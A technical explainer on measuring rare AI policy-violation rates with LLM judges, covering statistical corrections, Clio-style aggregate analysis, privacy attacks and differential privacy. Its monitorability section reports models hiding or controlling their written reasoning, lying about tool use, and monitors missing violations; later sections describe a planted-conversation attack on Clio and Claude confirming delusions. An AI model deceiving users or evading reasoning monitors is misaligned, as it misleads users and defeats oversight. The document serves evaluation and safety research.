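Dobi and colleagues express the error as a fraction of the true rate, which is about *f*/*θ* − (1 − *r* + *f*). Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but *f*/*θ*, the contribution from false positives, grows without limit as *θ* approaches zero. The two kinds of error cancel when *θ* equals *f*/(1 − *r* + *f*), which is about 1% for the judge in the example. The judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts for the lowest possible false positive rate, subject to a minimum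 sensitivity.

False positives also make relative changes in the true rate look smaller. With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05%, halving the true rate from 0.056% to 0.028% lowers the measured rate by only a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.075%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

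Suppose the judge flags 200 of 200,000 turns, or 0.1%, with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05%. The corrected rate is 0.0005/0.8995, or about 0.056%. About 100 of the flags are false alarms. The other 100 are real, and they imply about 111 violations in total because the judge misses one in ten.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge barely distinguishes violations from acceptable responses. A judge with *r* = 0.9 does not have this problem. For rare violations, the problem is the numerator, which is a small difference between two small numbers, one of which the analyst knows only roughly.

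Suppose people check 10,000 acceptable responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of them. The estimate of *f* is then 0.05%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.02% to 0.12%. At the lower end, the corrected violation rate is about 0.09%. At the upper end, *f* exceeds the measured rate, so the corrected rate is negative. Even with 10,000 human labels, the analyst can't tell whether the model breaks the rule about once in 1,100 turns or hardly ever.

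### How many human labels it takes

The variance of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from. It is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + *θ*² Var(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)² Var(*f*)] / (*r* − *f*)²

where Var(*r*) and Var(*f*) are the squared standard errors of the two estimates. The multiplier *θ*² is tiny for rare violations, so an imprecise *r* does little harm, while (1 − *θ*)² is almost 1. If the analyst estimated *r* from 100 known violations, about 90% of the variance in the example comes from *f*. Running the judge on ten million more turns would remove only the 9% that comes from the measured rate.

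Most of the human labels should therefore go to acceptable responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels. In this example, the rule calls for labelling about 70 acceptable responses for every violation. Even with that split, reducing the standard error to 20% of the corrected rate would take more than 100,000 acceptable responses. Labelling about 45,000 random turns by hand would give the same precision without a judge.

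Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited use of the judge. For rare violations and *r* = 0.9, *f* must be below roughly 70% of the true rate. In the example, *f* is 90% of the true rate, so the condition isn't met. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

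Far fewer labels are enough when the thing being counted is common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on the same scientific paper were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The confidence intervals came from resampling the papers 10,000 times, each time redrawing the two error rates and recalculating the correction. Resampling whole papers accounts for similarities between pairs from the same paper, and an analyst of chatbot traffic could resample whole users for the same reason. But 94 negative cases are too few to correct an estimate of rare violations. Even if GPT-5.4 had made no mistakes on them, its false positive rate *f* could have been as high as 3%, thirty times a violation rate of 0.1%.

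People can remove false positives with less labelling by reading only the flagged turns, of which the example has 200. If they confirm 100, dividing by *r* = 0.9 again gives about 111 violations, or 0.056%, and random sampling adds a relative standard error of about 10%. These 200 labels give a better estimate than the earlier 100,000 did because *f* no longer has to be estimated. The remaining uncertainty is in *r*, which is hard to measure because only about 11 missed violations lie among the 199,800 unflagged turns, and a random check of a few thousand of those turns would probably find none. Analysts can instead test the judge on known violations, but somebody had to notice those first, so the resulting *r* is likely to be too high.

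Overestimating *r* can make the estimated failure rate much too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked live agents handling customers' transactions, and estimates its sensitivity at about 0.2, counted by pattern of failure rather than by turn. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 per response flagged 10% of responses, with no false positives, half of all responses would be faulty. The paper's judge flagged nothing on one dataset. In that case, if there are no false positives, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of zero whatever the sensitivity, so the absence of flags from such a judge is almost uninformative.

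### Why validation cases must come from the same sample design

The false positive rate is an average over all acceptable responses, so it depends on the mix of subjects. Suppose 1% of acceptable responses concern sensitive subjects, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of these and 0.02% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 0.05%. An analyst who builds a validation set with equal numbers from both groups, perhaps because the sensitive cases are more instructive, will get 1.5%. Using that figure in the correction would make the corrected rate negative for almost any measured rate. A validation set of only recipes and spreadsheet formulas would underestimate the false positive rate, making the corrected rate too high.

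Dobi and colleagues draw validation cases with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and give them the same weights. The resulting error rates apply to the traffic the analyst wants to describe, even if the judge performs worse on risky or popular posts.

The mix of conversations can also change after validation. If a news event doubles the number of conversations about suicide, the judge in the example will raise more false alarms even though neither the judge nor the model has changed. For this reason, before accepting a sudden rise in a rare violation as real, Dobi and colleagues run the judge again on the same posts and have experts check the flags that contribute most to the estimate.

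Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors *r* and *f* alongside it. It applies the correction when *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. By that rule, the worked example would need the correction, since *f* is half the measured rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating *r* and *f* separately, an analyst can measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on a random subsample and shift the full result by that amount. This is prediction-powered inference, and its basic estimator is

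corrected rate = judge's rate on all turns + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled turns

Suppose the judge flags 0.1% of 200,000 turns, and people label another 10,000 random turns. In those 10,000, the judge flags 10 turns, 5 of them wrongly, and people find 6 violations, including one the judge missed. The adjustment is (6 − 10)/10,000, or −0.04 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.06%. Its standard error is about 0.025 points, no better than using only the human labels (6 violations in 10,000 turns), because the judge's false alarms add as much noise as its correct flags remove.

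A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also evaluates, lets the analyst decide how much to rely on the judge:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled turns + *λ* × (judge's rate on all turns − judge's rate on labelled turns)

Setting *λ* = 0 gives the human rate alone, and setting *λ* = 1 gives the basic estimator. The analyst chooses *λ* to minimise the variance. In the example, the best value is about 0.5, which gives a standard error of about 0.019 points, 22% lower than with human labels alone. The gain is modest because half of the judge's flags are wrong.

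Both versions assume that the labelled turns are a random sample of the traffic to which the correction applies. Lee and colleagues simulated a case where the true rate differed between the labelled data and the data under study, while the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate did not.

The size of this bias depends on *λ*. Suppose an analyst reuses old human labels after the true rate has fallen from 0.06% to 0.03%, and the judge's sensitivity is still 0.9. The basic estimator gives about 0.033%, but setting *λ* = 0.5 gives about 0.047%, because the estimate then relies more on the old human rate. A developer that tracks rates every week therefore needs fresh labels for prediction-powered inference. It can reuse *r* and *f* in the Rogan–Gladen formula for longer, as long as the judge flags violations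 and acceptable responses at the same rates as before. It can also reuse them for another model if those rates are the same, but that model's violations may be harder to recognise.

### Agreement with people, and what happens when the judge changes

Many publications report only how often a judge agrees with people. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether models broke rules that businesses might set for their own assistants. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 between two human annotators and 0.51 between humans and the judge. If half of the responses were violations, those values would mean matching labels on about 87% and 76% of responses.

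Varshney and colleagues ran this check on a small sample from their hardest setting, in which an attacking model steers GPT-4o towards a violation over several turns. The judge may do better on ordinary conversations. But kappa can't be used to correct a violation rate in any setting, because it combines misses and false alarms in one number. Two judges can have the same kappa even if one underestimates the rate by missing many violations and the other overestimates it by raising many false alarms.

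Pinterest reports the two errors separately. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each of several judges and a single human reviewer on expert-labelled reference sets for two policies.

| Judge | Sensitivity, policy A | False positive rate, policy A | Sensitivity, policy B | False positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
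| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

On policy A, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise sensitivity by 18 points and the false positive rate by 6. Changing the prompt can matter almost as much. When GPT-5.4 received the complete policy document, its sensitivity on policy A rose from 8 points below the human reviewer's to 2 points above, and its false positive rate rose from 2.7 points below the reviewer's to 2.3 points above.

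These differences don't carry over directly to live traffic. A false positive rate can't be negative, so the human reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable posts for policy A. This suggests that the reference set contains many borderline cases, which are less common in everyday use. But much smaller differences would still distort the measured rate of a rare violation. If a new judge has a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the measured rate in the worked example rises from 0.1% to 0.15% without any change in the model.

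A developer can detect such a jump by running the old and new judges on the same responses before switching. To keep a time series comparable, it also has to relabel older samples with the new judge, as Pinterest does periodically. When Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's test results for GPT-5 and later models, they used recomputed GPT-5 figures because the judges had changed since the original GPT-5 system card. Developers who rent a judge from another company have less control, since the provider may update or withdraw the model.

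### Judges that read the model's reasoning

Some violations are hard to recognise from the answer alone. If a model says it searched the web and found nothing, the claim may be true, mistaken or a lie. Williams and colleagues therefore gave the judge the model's full reasoning for categories such as deception about tools, though not for disallowed content, which is visible in the answer. A passage in which the model plans to pretend that it ran a search shows that the claim is a lie. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

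A model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A judge that relied on such mentions would miss most cases. Later work by Zaman and Srivastava, which Exame also reports, suggests that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named.

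There is now evidence that models' reasoning is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One such property is that models need to write out the steps of a hard problem. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar range for GPT-6 Astra, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on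 a different set of tasks. Its authors had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7% of instructions to alter its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Because the models were explicitly told to alter their reasoning, these figures don't show how often models hide anything from a judge in ordinary use, and AISI gives no figure for that either. OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over written reasoning. It concludes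 that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

A measured violation rate can fall even if the model's behaviour hasn't improved. Williams and colleagues' "fabricated facts" category requires a sign in the model's reasoning that the fact was invented. If a new model invented facts just as often but its reasoning lacked that sign in half the cases, the measured rate would fall from 322 to about 161 per 100,000 turns.

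Neither correction would reveal the problem if the human reviewers read the same reasoning as the judge, because they would miss the same cases. The judge's sensitivity would still appear to be 0.9. Reviewers need evidence from outside the reasoning, such as server logs that show whether a search took place, or a check that a cited source exists. Logs can establish that a claim was false but not whether the model knew it was, so a developer may have to redefine some categories by what happened instead of what the model intended.

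### Errors that a judge shares with the model

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to judge GPT-5-series models. A judge from the same family as the model it judges may share much of its training data and its standards for what is acceptable. If both models treat a false statement as true, the judge will not flag it. AISI warns of such correlated failures between related models.

Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%. At that miss rate, the measured violation rate would be about half the true one, before any false positives. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the judge missed more violations with the reasoning. The reasoning may have offered a plausible excuse for each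 action, which the judge accepted. The test had no judge from another company, so it can't show how much of the error comes from using a judge in the same model family. Other experiments have found that access to reasoning helps judges catch problems they would otherwise miss, so a developer has to measure sensitivity both with and without it.

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each miss 10% of violations independently will miss 2.8% by majority vote, but if they all miss the same 10%, the vote will still miss 10%. Judges from different developers are more likely to make different mistakes, though they too may have learned from similar text. Access restrictions can prevent evaluators from combining such judges. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models only with OpenAI models, and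 AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Shared errors can also bias comparisons between developers. Suppose two models each break a rule in 1% of turns, and the judge catches 70% of violations by the model from its own family but 90% of violations by the other. With no false positives, the measured rates are 0.7% and 0.9%, so the model from the judge's family appears safer. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the difference only if people have labelled enough violations from each model to estimate the judge's sensitivity separately for each.

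## Tools that analyse conversations in aggregate without people reading them

People normally check a judge's labels by reading conversations, many of which contain medical, financial or work details that users would not want a stranger to see. AI developers have therefore built tools in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations. These tools can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. They can also count known kinds, but errors in those counts are harder to find when nobody reads the underlying conversations.

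### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. The tool takes a sample of conversations and extracts several "facets" from each, which are answers to fixed questions. A program can compute the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences a question such as what the user is asking for. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

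Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into *k* clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be in the many thousands. Anthropic does not publish the values of *k* it uses, because they could show how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

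Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again without private details. An automated check then removes any cluster whose description still reveals private information. Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad category such as writing assistance to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

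### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic staff checked each step by hand on a small scale. They read 200 conversations and judged the summary accurate for 93% of the randomly chosen ones and 98% of those that safety systems had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Across 183 clusters containing 5,904 conversations, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

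To test the whole Clio pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which may have affected both the test conversations and Clio's handling of them. The lower figure is more relevant to finding violations, because that work mainly involves harmful material.

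The privacy test scored text from 1, for text that could identify an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying detail. A score of 3 or higher was acceptable, and a 3 meant the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. An automated auditor scored 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

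This is good evidence that Clio removes most private details in normal use, but the sample of clusters was small. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, the test covered about 50 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with leaks in up to 6%. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. However, Clio uses the same kind of automated check to remove bad clusters, so a leak that the model fails to recognise could pass both the filter and the test.

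### Using clusters to find a classifier's mistakes

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude gave each of 500,000 random conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they diverged suggested possible classifier errors.

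Several clusters had many flags but low concern scores. They included requests to improve a CV, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Other clusters had high scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

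That 31% is not the classifiers' sensitivity, because some of the role-play may have broken no rule. The comparison used a model's score as its standard, and that score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations. The score also covers the user's request, so a conversation can score as concerning even if Claude refused. The comparison is most useful for deciding which conversations people should label. For example, if a classifier misses translations, an analyst can treat them as a separate group in a stratified sample and label more of them.

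For this safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without some of its privacy protections. These runs have no minimum cluster size and no automated audit of the cluster descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this approach to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the cluster broke Anthropic's usage policy.

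### Why the size of a cluster is not a rate

Suppose Clio groups 500 conversations under the title "Invent academic sources". The cluster is a good reason to investigate whether the model invents sources, but it doesn't show that the model did so 500 times. The title is based on 50 summaries, each a model's interpretation of a conversation, and some conversations may be in the cluster only because no other cluster was closer.

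The question put to the model can also lead it to report problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a facet requires a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even where it behaved well. The resulting clusters overstate how frequent and serious the problems are. Clio's prompts add to this by telling Claude to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer, or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

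Estimating a rate requires asking the same closed question about every conversation in a random sample and counting the answers. Clio can also do this, because it tallies the answers to multiple-choice facets. The model that answers is acting as a judge, so someone has to measure its error rates, as with any other judge. The sampling method also matters. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues drew Claude's responses at random and then kept one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. For others, they drew conversations with equal probability, which suits a rate per conversation.

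Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each wrote their own questions and ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only aggregated results. The wording of the questions affected the results, and errors caused by wording were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it suspected a badly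 phrased prompt.

### What a minimum cluster size hides

A minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide rare violations. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample has 250,000, a kind of failure has to occur in at least 20 of every 100,000 conversations to form a cluster, even if the algorithm groups all the cases together. GPT-5.4 broke its self-harm rule in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. At the same rate per conversation, the sample would contain about nine cases. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies. With a minimum of 500, a failure as common as GPT-5.4's harassment violations, at 63.4 per 100,000, would not form a cluster either.

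Rare cases can be missed even when no cluster is below the minimum size, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. Ten cases of a new failure may end up in a cluster of 1,000 ordinary conversations on the same subject. The model that describes the cluster is given 50 of the 1,000 summaries, so there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is included. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

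A larger sample helps, since a minimum of 50 in ten million conversations is only 0.5 per 100,000. Using a classifier to pick out suspected violations before clustering also helps, because the cluster descriptions then summarise only those conversations. The resulting clusters must still meet the minimum.

A count alone reveals less private information than a description. If a developer reports that its model broke a rule in three of a million conversations, readers learn almost nothing about who had them. Anthropic still suppresses small categories, although readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. In its example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high. A developer estimating a violation rate could publish the overall count of a rare violation and withhold only the descriptions.

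### The disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio both to estimate rates and to describe what lay behind them. They wanted to know how often conversations with Claude could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They call this situational disempowerment. A user's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have such an effect.

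The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential and on four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the AI. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Claude then wrote descriptions of the relevant behaviour, and Clio clustered them.

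| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it was realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

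Not all of these are violations. Confirming a delusion would break a rule in most specifications, but when a user leaves moral judgement to an AI, the model may still have responded well.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of potential. Clusters of moderate or severe reality distortion alone contained 7,200 conversations, about 0.5% of the sample.

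The clusters show what kinds of conversation these numbers count. In one, Claude told users that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved they were under surveillance, often using emphatic words like "CONFIRMED". In another, over 50 to 100 exchanges, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send as written. The clusters also revealed a flaw in the ratings. The classifier for authority projection was meant to flag users who treat the AI as their superior, but one cluster it flagged consisted of users who made the AI call them "Master".

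The last column of the table covers conversations that contain signs of an actual effect. Some users acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues looked for such signs wherever the potential was moderate or severe, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% doesn't give the rate at which severe potential leads to harm.

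They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who are misled may never realise it or may not return to say so. That holds only if the classifier raised few false alarms, which they barely tested. They adjusted its prompts until it agreed with their judgement on a handful of true cases. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious hits when they searched for those cases, but they give no false positive rate. The transcripts also can't show whether a user would have ended the relationship or believed the theory without Claude.

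### Can the validation support a rate below one in a thousand?

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076%. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%, but the rate's reliability also depends on the screen and on Opus 4.5's ratings.

To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one severity level on 96%. The 96% figure is little evidence that the severe rate is accurate, because a moderate case rated severe counts as a success. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones, so on live traffic it would score about 99.9% for reality distortion without finding any severe cases.

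Exact agreement is more relevant, but 50 conversations are far too few, because even a perfect result would be compatible with a false positive rate of 6%. A much lower rate would still matter, since the 1,140 severe cases are only about 1% of the conversations that passed the screen. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 0.5% of the non-severe conversations in that group as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false alarms and the true rate would be about 0.04%. To show that false alarms make up no more than a tenth of the severe cases, reviewers would have to check about 2,900 random non-severe conversations that had passed the screen and find none wrongly rated severe.

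The test's error rates also don't apply to ordinary traffic. The test conversations were in English and came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe, which was sensible for checking whether Opus 4.5 recognises severe cases at all. With only one labeller, there is no measure of how often people would agree with one another.

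The screen worked better, removing 78% of 5,000 rated conversations but only about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also removed 12% of conversations with severe reality distortion in live traffic, correcting for that would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.086%. However, the screen removed 93% of live traffic, which evidently had a different mix of conversations. The test also treated the full classifier's ratings as correct, so it could not detect cases that both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 missed.

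If there were no false alarms, the true rate would exceed one in a thousand if the screen and the ratings together missed more than 24% of severe cases. That would happen if the screen missed 12% and Opus 4.5 caught fewer than 86% of the rest, and the validation can't rule this out. The evidence therefore supports a rate of around one in a thousand, but doesn't firmly establish that the rate is below that. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not provide high-precision estimates.

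The efficient remedy would again be for people to read flagged cases, here a random sample of the conversations rated severe, but the aggregate approach exists to avoid that kind of access. A developer could ask affected users for consent, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also let a few authorised reviewers read a small sample and publish only the resulting error rate.

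### An attack on Clio and Anthropic's reply

Clio's privacy protections rely largely on language models following instructions to leave out private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could defeat these protections by planting conversations in the data. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using public conversations from WildChat mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published cluster descriptions.

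In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for 39% of targets when the pipeline used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen models. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded for 22%. Larger samples gave much more protection. A cautious version of the attack, which guessed only when the descriptions contained a match, worked on 26% of targets with Claude models when the attacker knew five symptoms. This fell to 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. There were 100 targets, so the last figure is based on two conversations, but the attacker's answers were correct in both.

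Annamalai and colleagues also found that, even without an attack, Claude 3 Haiku named the disease in 49% of its summaries of the medical conversations. This is consistent with the 1.5% that Tamkin and colleagues reported, because they sampled all kinds of conversations and counted only details that could identify a person or small group. A disease alone seldom identifies anyone, but it can when combined with facts that an acquaintance already knows.

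Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it. Before publishing results from its 2026 pilot, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions. Anthropic reports that they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know the sampling period in advance, and the conversations would have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

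Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test their attack, because the auditors worked only from finished results. They add that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's design before it runs, and that malicious users have reportedly sent AI services very large numbers of automated conversations.

The audit is evidence that the published descriptions are safe against someone who only reads them, but it doesn't show what a more active attacker could do. Random sampling is a stronger defence than the experiments suggest, because the experiments always included the target's conversation in the data. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, any particular one has only a 0.25% chance of inclusion. Sampling therefore makes a leak unlikely, but it doesn't protect someone whose conversation is drawn.

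Planted conversations could also distort a violation rate. If a sample contains nine genuine cases of a rare violation, nine planted ones would double the estimate. Anthropic treats this as a research integrity problem and considers planting conversations impractical for the same reasons.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a tool publishes. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

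P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + *δ*

With *ε* = 1 and *δ* close to zero, including someone's conversations can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, and even if the attacker has planted conversations, because it applies to every possible dataset.

A procedure that reports a simple count can meet this definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, provided each person can change the count by at most 1. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 1.4 when *ε* = 1. For the 1,140 severe cases in Sharma and colleagues' sample, this would be an error of about 0.1%, compared with a sampling error of about 3%. If each user could contribute up to ten conversations, the noise would be ten times as large but still smaller than the sampling error. An error of 1.4 would be substantial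 for a count of three, however. A developer could publish most violation rates with a formal privacy guarantee and almost no loss of accuracy, though the noise would not correct the judge's mistakes.

Descriptions are harder to protect because a single conversation can add an unusual phrase to one. Tamkin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using differential privacy in Clio. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google, offers a solution. As in Clio, a model first extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. Urania then forms clusters with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes and keyword counts, and keeps only the keywords that remain frequent. A language model writes each cluster's description from those keywords. A name that an earlier model failed to remove would be very unlikely to reach the description unless many people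 had used it.

This protection has a cost for rare cases. One standard method publishes a keyword only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold of

1 + (*m*/*ε*) × ln(*m*/(2*δ*))

where *m* is the number of keywords each person can contribute. With *ε* = 1, *δ* = one in a million and *m* = 1, the threshold is about 14 people. With five keywords per person it rises to about 75. These settings are only illustrative, but any method of this kind must suppress words that very few people used, so a formal guarantee hides rare violations much as Clio's minimum cluster size does.

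The published comparisons do not give a single figure for Urania's loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared it with a Clio-like pipeline without formal privacy, measuring how well the descriptions preserved words and meaning. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), a study in which Google applied Urania to real usage data, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones. This preference is weak evidence of accuracy, since a description built from common keywords may read well by leaving out the exceptions.

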